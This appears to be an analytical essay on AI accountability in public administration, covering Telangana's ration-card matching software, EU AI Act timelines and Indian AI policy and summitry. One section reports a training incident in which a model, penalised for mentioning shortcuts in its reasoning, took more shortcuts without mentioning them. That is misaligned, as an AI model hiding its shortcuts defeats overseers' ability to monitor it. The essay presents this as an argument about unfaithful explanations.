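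As of late 2026, the duties in Articles 13 and 14 do not yet apply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them, partly because technical standards were late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, they will apply to the listed uses from 2 December 2027 and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028.

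Article 86 appears to have applied since 2 August 2026, because it is in a different chapter from the sections containing Articles 13 and 14, which the amended *Article 113* postpones. Anyone who relies on it now may get little, because the rules that classify systems as high-risk and require developers to supply the information behind an explanation will not apply to the listed uses for about another year.

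### A lost food ration in Telangana

The Pulitzer Center's *How an Algorithm Denied Food to Thousands of Poor in India’s Telangana* (2024) describes the case of Bismillah Bee, a 67-year-old widow in Hyderabad who peels garlic for a living and shares three rooms with 12 relatives. Her late husband, Syed Ali, pulled a rickshaw. Software used by the state of Telangana confused him with a car owner named Syed Hyder Ali, and car owners cannot hold a food security card. The card would have let the family buy rice for one rupee a kilogram instead of about 40.

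The software, Samagra Vedika, draws on up to 30 government databases to build a profile of each resident. Departments record names and addresses differently, so it has to estimate which records belong to the same person. According to Amnesty International (2024), this kind of software usually discards pairs of records that clearly differ, scores the remaining pairs for similarity, and groups the likely matches. Accepting weak matches will link poor families to cars they don't own, but requiring strong matches will miss some real car owners.

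Officials still had to verify applications themselves. They could simply accept the software's answer, but they had to provide reasons and evidence to overrule it. This almost reverses the duty to give reasons, since an official who followed the software and refused a family food had less to explain than one who overruled it.

Between 2014 and 2019, Telangana cancelled more than 1.86 million ration cards and rejected 142,086 new applications, all without notice. The activist SQ Masood challenged the cancellations in court. In April 2022 the Supreme Court ordered field checks of about 1.9 million cancelled cards. According to The News Minute, the court also said that the state should have been more cautious. 491,899 people applied for a check. By July 2022 officials had processed 205,734 of these applications and approved 15,471, or 7.5% of those processed.

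That percentage doesn't measure the software's error rate. Families with a good case were probably more likely to apply, while some of the poorest may never have heard of the checks. The cancellations also began two years before the food scheme started using the software. The government had put the rate of wrong vehicle and house matches at under 5% and said it had corrected most of them. Even so, when officials reviewed cases again, they thought that more than 15,000 families who had lost cards should have them.

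Under the Indian cases, a lawful order cancelling Bee's card would need to contain roughly the following:

- the rule that excludes a family owning a four-wheeled vehicle;
- the car's registration number, with the owner's recorded name and address;
- the details that matched Syed Ali's record, those that did not, and why the official concluded that both records described one man;
- what the family said when the official put this to them, and the result of any home visit;
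- the name of the official responsible and the way to appeal.

Hardly any of this requires the source code. Even if the software was opaque, its mistake was easy to check. With help from a non-profit, Bee found the registration number and traced the real owner. An official could have done the same before cancelling the card.

Officials then accepted the error but refused her again, saying the family's income was too high. The reporters found that it was not. In *Mohinder Singh Gill v Chief Election Commissioner* (1978), the Supreme Court held that an order must be judged by the reasons it gives, and that officials cannot defend it later with new ones. The state could have opened a fresh inquiry into Bee's income, but it could not properly use income to defend a refusal based on a car.

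Telangana's senior technology official, Jayesh Ranjan, replied that the old in-person checks had been opaque and corrupt. This is a serious point, because human discretion can be unfair. But speaking orders, which state the reasons for a decision, would address the problem better than unexplained software does, because a corrupt official finds it harder to refuse people when he must write down why.

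### When the explanation is not the cause

Bee could disprove the stated reason because it concerned a car, which existed outside the software. A claim about what happened inside a model is much harder to disprove. Post-hoc methods like Guestrin's only approximate the model near one case, and the approximation can be wrong. When systems write their own explanations, training can also change the explanation without changing the behaviour.

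Google described such a case in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, published on 13 October 2026. During one training run, it accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to a model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google gave this as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

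This was an accident in training a language model, so the figures don't measure how often ration software would mislead anyone. But the incentive could easily recur. If a government rewarded a system for writing orders that survived appeal, the system might learn to write better orders while making the same decisions.

Human officials also invent respectable reasons afterwards, and courts have coped. Often a court only needs to know whether the facts are true and justify the result. Bee's order, for example, would have been wrong no matter what had produced it. In such cases, Sinha's proposal can work even if the explanation is unfaithful, provided that somebody checks the facts independently.

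Relevancy, by contrast, concerns what actually influenced the decision. If a lender's model relied on religion but its stated reason was income, checking the applicant's income would not reveal this. An auditor would have to change the applicant's apparent religion, keep everything else the same, and see whether the result changed. Sinha treats audits as an aid to giving reasons, but here they would be the main way to test whether the decision relied on irrelevant factors.

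In *The Impoverished Publicness of Algorithmic Decision Making* (2024), the legal scholar Neli Frost doubts that solving opacity would be enough. Frost argues that officials serve the public partly by debating with one another and using practical knowledge they cannot write down, and that machine learning inevitably weakens this. "Inevitably" seems too strong for a program that only matches records. Still, Bee told the reporters that officials would have seen how the family lived if they had visited, and nobody did.

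### What governments buy

When reporters asked for Samagra Vedika's source code, the state refused because the developer, Posidex Technologies, had "rights over" it. Amnesty International tried to audit the matching software but could not get the access it needed. A public body cannot disclose what its supplier is entitled to keep secret, so the contract between them may already have determined how much someone can find out when she loses her rations.

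Sinha (2025), in *AI Procurement and the Capture of Public Purpose*, argues that suppliers' influence starts even earlier. A government should consult the public about a problem, then study different ways to solve it before deciding what to buy, but Sinha thinks this order has reversed. Technology companies persuade officials that a product is essential, and officials who lack the expertise to judge it adopt the companies' account of the problem. Large projects with narrow tender requirements leave few eligible bidders, which makes it harder to demand better terms.

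Sinha applies this duty to the European Commission, which has committed €1.3 billion to AI between 2025 and 2027, citing competitiveness and strategic autonomy. He writes that these goals may be legitimate, but that the Commission has not justified treating AI as the main way to achieve them. EU treaty law already requires EU institutions to give reasons for their acts. Sinha wants them to give reasons for buying AI too, with evidence that the technology suits the need.

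His main example is digital identity, where he blames a small group of vendors for systems that exclude people and enable surveillance. His list of vendors is rather loose, since it includes an industry association and MOSIP, an open-source platform that governments can use without buying a proprietary product. The article also doesn't document any tender in which a supplier changed a government's aims, so it is more persuasive about the incentives than about how often this happens. Sinha puts the final responsibility on governments, which sign the contracts and could insist on more.

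Telangana says it bought Samagra Vedika through an ordinary open tender, but competition alone evidently did not give the public access to the code. The second Mozilla essay suggests a more useful safeguard, requiring the contractor to supply documentation before the system goes into use. A government has most leverage then because it can still choose another supplier. In January 2024, South First's *Telangana employs same tech to issue new ration cards* reported that the state was using the same software to assess new applicants.

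## India's AI plans, Aadhaar and the voice of developing countries

Telangana could use its record-matching software as it did partly because India had no specific rules for public bodies that use AI, and the government's early AI plans added few. In 2018 the government's policy think tank, NITI Aayog, published a national AI strategy as a discussion paper. It identified healthcare, agriculture, education, smart cities and transport as the areas where AI could do the most good.

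CIS replied with a short critique by nine authors, with Sinha listed third. In *NITI Aayog Discussion Paper*, Abraham, Hickok and colleagues called the strategy "a welcome step" but objected to much of it.

### The CIS response of 2018

NITI Aayog had proposed a sophisticated surveillance system for its smart cities, along with software to monitor social media, so that the authorities could follow people's movements online and offline. The CIS authors thought this conflicted with due process and with the rule that police need reasonable grounds to suspect someone, since the system would watch everyone in a city, whether or not they were suspected of anything.

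NITI Aayog also wanted to work with industry on rules for each sector. Abraham and colleagues thought this relied too heavily on companies regulating themselves, since India lacked strong industry bodies that could hold their members to a code. They preferred an earlier expert report's proposal on privacy, under which industry would write binding standards and a Privacy Commissioner would approve and enforce them.

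They found the strategy "completely silent on redress and remedy". It did not discuss a right to an explanation or a right to opt out of automated processing. Some technologists expect a biased system to correct itself as it trains on more data, but the CIS authors answered that people must not lose rights or services in the meantime. Families in Telangana suffered roughly that kind of loss.

On safety, they wanted a kill switch on every "kinetic" AI system, which presumably means any machine that moves, such as a driverless car. They also wanted to require a human in the loop, a person who reviews the output and can override it, wherever a system poses significant risks to safety or human rights. They spent about a sentence on each demand. Switching off a car at speed may not be safe, and they did not say what would make a human reviewer competent, a question Radhakrishnan and Sinha took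 up two years later.

NITI Aayog had called India an "ideal test-bed" for AI, as part of a plan to make the country a "garage" for emerging economies. India had no comprehensive privacy law at the time, so the CIS authors objected that Indians would become test subjects for technologies with unknown effects. Sinha and colleagues were milder in their own policy agenda that September. They thought the garage plan might give India influence if it met certain conditions, such as clear benefits for India from each project. Sinha has since returned to the harsher view, describing the country in *India Will Host the Next Global AI Summit* (2025) as a "low-rights legal environment ripe for untested technological experiments".

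### Checking Sinha's charges against the 2025 guidelines

In November 2025 the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) released AI governance guidelines that an expert committee had drafted. In *India's New AI Governance Plan is Much Ado About Nothing*, Sinha (2025) wrote that they achieved little beyond letting the government "tick off the need for a governance framework" before it hosted an international AI summit in February 2026.

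Sinha is right that the plan relies on existing law. In MeitY's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025), the committee concluded that India needs no separate AI law for now, because statutes on information technology, data protection, consumer protection and crime already cover many of the risks. The committee cited the 2023 data protection Act as the law on training models with personal data without consent, but that Act is still not fully in force.

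However, the committee did more here than Sinha acknowledges. It called for an urgent review of gaps in the law and gave examples, such as AI that reads medical scans and could help people choose a child's sex unlawfully. It also asked whether purpose limitation is compatible with modern AI, a difficulty Sinha had raised in 2016. Sinha took this difficulty as a reason to add other protections, whereas the committee recommended considering changes to data protection law "to encourage innovation", which points towards a looser rule.

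The charge of self-regulation is mostly fair. The committee itself defines voluntary measures as having no legal force and no penalties. It hopes to attract companies to them by offering public certificates, technical help and access to regulatory sandboxes, which are controlled trials with some legal immunity. But it also wants complaint procedures to be mandatory, and expects to turn some voluntary measures into requirements as the industry matures. Sinha's article seems to treat the proposed AI Governance Group as part of the shift to self-regulation, whereas the committee describes it as a body of government agencies that would coordinate policy.

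His criticism on liability holds up well. The committee favours a graded system that bases a company's responsibility on its function, the risk it could anticipate and how much care it took. This doesn't settle who pays when a hospital uses a developer's faulty diagnostic tool. The committee also notes, but doesn't quite adopt, a proposal that financial regulators be "tolerant" of first or one-off errors.

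Sinha goes too far when he writes that any specificity "is reserved for the issue of regulating deepfakes". The committee also discusses a copyright exception for training AI and a national database of AI incidents that would draw on local databases. It suggests automatic circuit breakers for share trading that is too fast for humans to supervise. None of this was binding, though, and the binding rules that came in 2026 were about deepfakes. A narrower criticism, that only the politically sensitive risk got enforceable rules, would have been hard to rebut. Police facial recognition, which Sinha says the government avoids addressing, is not among the examples in the committee's six categories of risk.

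He also does not credit the committee for taking up several things CIS had asked for in 2018. The committee drew on public feedback, proposed to review existing laws sector by sector, and recommended human review at critical decision points. Its proposals remain recommendations, so they give a person harmed by a public system no new claim.

### The government's case for restraint

MeitY's top civil servant, S. Krishnan, described a "conscious and deliberate approach of not leading with regulation". The committee holds that, other things being equal, responsible innovation should come before cautionary restraint. It expects AI to raise productivity, create jobs, and reach people in their own languages in farming, health and education. It argues that heavy rules could stifle a young industry and that India's regulators have limited capacity. It adds that voluntary measures can adapt quickly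 and provide evidence for binding rules later.

According to the Press Information Bureau's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), a government summary, regulators should prioritise "real and present harm" and threats to life, livelihood or well-being. They should avoid licences and mandatory approvals unless necessary.

The argument about evidence is the strongest of these, since India lacks good data on AI failures and could easily regulate the wrong things. But it holds only if somebody reports the failures. The committee wants organisations to report their own incidents to the database without fear of penalties, and individuals to report too. A welfare office has little reason to disclose that it wrongly cancelled thousands of ration cards, and the families may not know that software was involved. Cancelled rations are also a present threat to livelihood, so by the government's own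 test they should be among the first harms it regulates.

### What changed in 2026

The government amended its rules for internet platforms in 2026 to cover deepfakes and other AI-generated content and to shorten the deadlines for taking material down. On 11 June, the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, told the Press Trust of India that the country needs a new law specific to AI because the world had changed so much since the Information Technology Act of 2000. In *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*, Nadkarni (2026) thought this seemed to contradict the government's earlier position, but added that the new provisions might be part of a long-planned revision of the 2000 Act. Although the minister was speaking in an interview and not introducing a bill, he had conceded the main point on which Sinha and the committee differed.

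Other institutions moved faster. The Reserve Bank of India gave banks until 30 June to submit board-approved assessments of the cyber risks from the most advanced AI. On 24 June it published draft guidance on how lenders and credit information companies should manage the risks of their models, including those bought from outside suppliers. The committee had this kind of oversight in mind when it left enforcement to sectoral regulators. The Reserve Bank's work suggests that the approach can work where a regulator is strong, but welfare offices and police forces have no equivalent regulator.

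On 2 July the Supreme Court set aside the orders of two company law tribunals because the orders relied on precedents that AI had invented and attributed to the Supreme Court itself. Nadkarni calls the ruling India's clearest statement yet of the human-in-the-loop principle. The case also shows that a human in the loop can still miss errors, since tribunal members had presumably read the citations.

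### Joining AI to Aadhaar

Sinha observes that the guidelines treat AI as an extension of digital public infrastructure, the state-backed shared systems for identity, payments and data exchange. The committee recommends integrating the two, and names Aadhaar and the payment system UPI as ways to reach vast numbers of people, with privacy and accountability supposedly built into the design. This approach has appeal for a country with scarce computing power because the infrastructure already exists and works at enormous scale.

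In 2020 Sinha, Vrinda Bhandari and Shruti Trikanad published *Governing ID* at CIS, a framework for judging identity systems that grew out of a project begun in 2019. It sets three kinds of test. Legality tests check whether a legislature has passed a clear law that limits the system's purpose and who may use it. Rights-based tests check whether the intrusion on privacy and the danger of excluding people are necessary and proportionate to the benefit. Risk-based tests assess what could go wrong, how badly, and whether the system's design and rules address it.

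CIS applied the framework to Kenya's Huduma Namba, a scheme to give every resident a single number linked to biometric data. Kenya's parliament had authorised it in 2018 through an omnibus law, a type normally used for minor amendments, which counts against its legality. The law also allowed officials to collect DNA and the GPS coordinates of people's homes. In January 2020 the High Court in Nairobi struck out those two powers as unjustified intrusions on privacy, and let the scheme go ahead only if the government first adopted proper regulations. Groups such as the Nubians, who have long struggled to obtain Kenyan identity papers, feared that a compulsory number would shut them out of public services altogether.

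Aadhaar has a similar history. Sinha (2024) recounts in *10 Years of Modi's Government* that people were challenging it in court by 2012, when no statute authorised it. Parliament passed the Aadhaar Act in 2016 as a spending bill, which let the government avoid a vote in the upper house, where it had no majority. The Attorney General's argument that Indians had no right to privacy delayed the litigation for nearly three years, by which time Aadhaar was, in Sinha's phrase, "too big to fail". The Supreme Court upheld most of the Act in 2018 but struck down the provision that let private companies demand Aadhaar.

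The sequence matters for AI because each new use is introduced after Aadhaar has become hard to refuse. A general recommendation to link AI to Aadhaar is too vague to assess under the CIS tests. Applying them requires a stated purpose, because using Aadhaar to let a farmer log in to a crop advice service raises few of the problems of using it to decide who is poor enough to receive rice.

There is also a serious argument for using a reliable common number across records. Telangana's software confused Bismillah Bee's husband with a car owner because it had to compare names and addresses, and a common number might have distinguished the two men. But it would also make it far easier to merge every record about a person, and a mistake attached to it could follow them from one office to the next.

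The committee's answer to the privacy problem is DEPA, an architecture that records a person's permission in a digital consent token before data moves between organisations. In the version for AI, the tokens would govern which data is used in training. This makes consent easier to verify, but it does not solve a problem that Sinha and Mason identified in 2016, which is that nobody can foresee how others will later use the data. The committee accepts that DEPA has a limited role in governing a model's effects after training.

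### Speaking for developing countries

India presents its digital infrastructure as a model for other countries. The AI Impact Summit, held in New Delhi in February 2026, was the first in its series to take place in the Global South. According to AI Now Institute (2026), official messaging presented it as a chance to "give voice to the Global South". In 2025, Sinha had hoped the summit would draw attention to open-source AI and to languages that existing models handle badly.

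The summit disappointed Sinha (2026). In *India's AI Summit Could Prove to be New Delhi's Lost Opportunity*, written during the event, he calls it essentially a trade fair, at which India sought investment from the same American companies whose dominance it said it wanted to reduce. In his view, "democratising" AI had come to mean more data and computing power for domestic firms, with little attention to rights or discrimination. He would have preferred the middle powers, countries other than the United States and China with some influence of their own, to pool resources and bargain together. His model was the UN climate conferences, where each meeting is supposed to build on the commitments of the last.

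The result partly supported Sinha's view. According to 9DASHLINE's *India’s AI summit contradictions could undermine its credibility*, 88 countries and international organisations endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, but it is not binding and has no means of enforcement. The endorsements show that India can convene countries and organisations. It is doubtful that they would have signed anything stronger, and Sinha doesn't say which middle powers were ready to.

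European law also influences developing countries through what scholars call the Brussels effect, in which governments and companies elsewhere adopt EU rules because they want access to the EU market. Sinha thinks that regulation from the Global North "rarely" translates well to emerging economies, where the state has less capacity and the problems are often more complex. *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South* (2026), from the Washington think tank ITIF, goes much further. It calls the effect "regulatory imperialism" and blames data protection laws modelled on Europe's for greatly hindering innovation. ITIF wants developing countries to have alternatives to harmonising with the EU on AI.

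Sinha shares some of that diagnosis but wants a different remedy. He calls India's ambition to find a "third way" laudable, and thinks that tools that let people store and control their own data might have worked alongside strong legal protection. In his view, India adopted untested technology and weakened the law. He now leads EDRi, and in its annual report (2026) he warned that the EU itself was weakening "hard-fought digital rights protections". This is compatible with his position on India, because a law worth defending in the EU may still need redesigning for a country with far fewer inspectors.

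ECDPM's *Beyond the ‘Brussels effect’* argues that the EU's regulatory approach may be reaching its limits, and that Europe should build open technical standards with India, Brazil and Japan. Sinha's experience of Indian data protection suggests some caution, because technical design ended up substituting for legal rights there.

Sinha is just as sceptical about digital sovereignty, the idea that a country should control its own data and digital systems. India's 2018 draft data protection bill would have required companies to keep a live copy of all personal data in the country. Large domestic firms such as Reliance supported this because they could afford the data centres, and so did Chinese companies such as Alibaba, which had already built some. The government cut the requirement back within a year. Sinha concludes that sovereignty has served "rhetorical ends, not concrete policymaking",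 usually giving way to lobbying and American pressure. That is too sweeping, because India has also adopted concrete measures, including the Reserve Bank's 2018 order to store payment data in the country and a subsidised computing programme that had more than 38,000 processors by late 2025.

### Extinction fears and the AI bubble

Sinha is skeptical of the most extreme claims about AI, whether hopeful or fearful. In his first essay for the Mozilla Foundation in 2024, he cited a survey of more than 700 researchers, half of whom put the chance of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment from AI at 10% or more. He called such fears "over-inflated". He wrote that current systems are essentially statistical models running on a great deal of data, and that talk of catastrophe distracts from dangers that are "far more prosaic".

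Sinha is similarly doubtful about the economics of AI. *Examining the Technical Critique That May Pop the AI Bubble* (Sinha, 2025) argues that paying customers are unlikely to cover the cost of building and running AI on its current path, so companies justify their spending with the promise of artificial general intelligence (AGI). That justification fails if AGI doesn't arrive roughly on schedule, and Sinha gives technical reasons to expect that it won't.

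Sinha considers whether a language model has a "world model", an internal picture of how things work that captures cause and effect. The test case is Othello-GPT, a small system trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. A 2023 study suggested that it had formed an internal picture of the board, but a 2024 study instead found a "bag of heuristics", many separate rules of thumb. Sinha provisionally sides with the 2024 study. He also cites a 2025 paper by Apple researchers in which models trained to reason step by step did very badly on complex problems, and suggests that more data and computing power may never fix this.

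The technical part of the case is much weaker. Sinha argued that these systems fail at complex problems because they lack understanding. But in July 2025, four months before the article, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. Olympiad problems take a long chain of reasoning that a contestant cannot look up. By June 2026 India's own regulators were treating the most advanced models as a cyber risk to banks, and Nadkarni reports that a deputy governor of the Reserve Bank confirmed it had issued advisories. Neither fact settles whether a model understands anything.

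The financial part doesn't depend on the technical one. Takshashila Institution's *The AI Investment Cycle* (2026) starts from the history of booms and busts and makes no forecast about AGI. Technologies that eventually transform an economy often raise productivity more slowly than investors hope, so investors can lose a fortune even if AI works. Sinha cited the economist Jason Furman for the claim that data centres accounted for 92% of American growth in early 2025, and inferred that AI was largely propping up the economy. That inference is shaky, because data centres are full of imported chips, and statisticians subtract imports when they calculate a country's output.

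The extinction question is harder to settle with evidence. Calling the systems statistical models doesn't settle it, because that describes how they work and tells us little about what they can do. In May 2023 Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the pioneers of neural networks, joined the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in signing a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. That November, India and other governments endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, which recognised that the most capable models could do serious, even catastrophic, harm. These warnings are judgements rather than measurements, and people with similar knowledge disagree widely, but they are enough to make "over-inflated" look too confident.

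Dismissing the fears is not the best reply to Sinha's other claim, about distraction. Present harms need attention whatever the later risk turns out to be. A family that loses its rations through a software error is owed a correction this year. It is also far from clear that concern about one crowds out concern about the other. MeitY's committee listed both loss of control and discrimination as risks, and in a single month the Reserve Bank asked banks about threats from the most advanced AI and drafted rules for the ordinary models that help decide who gets a loan.
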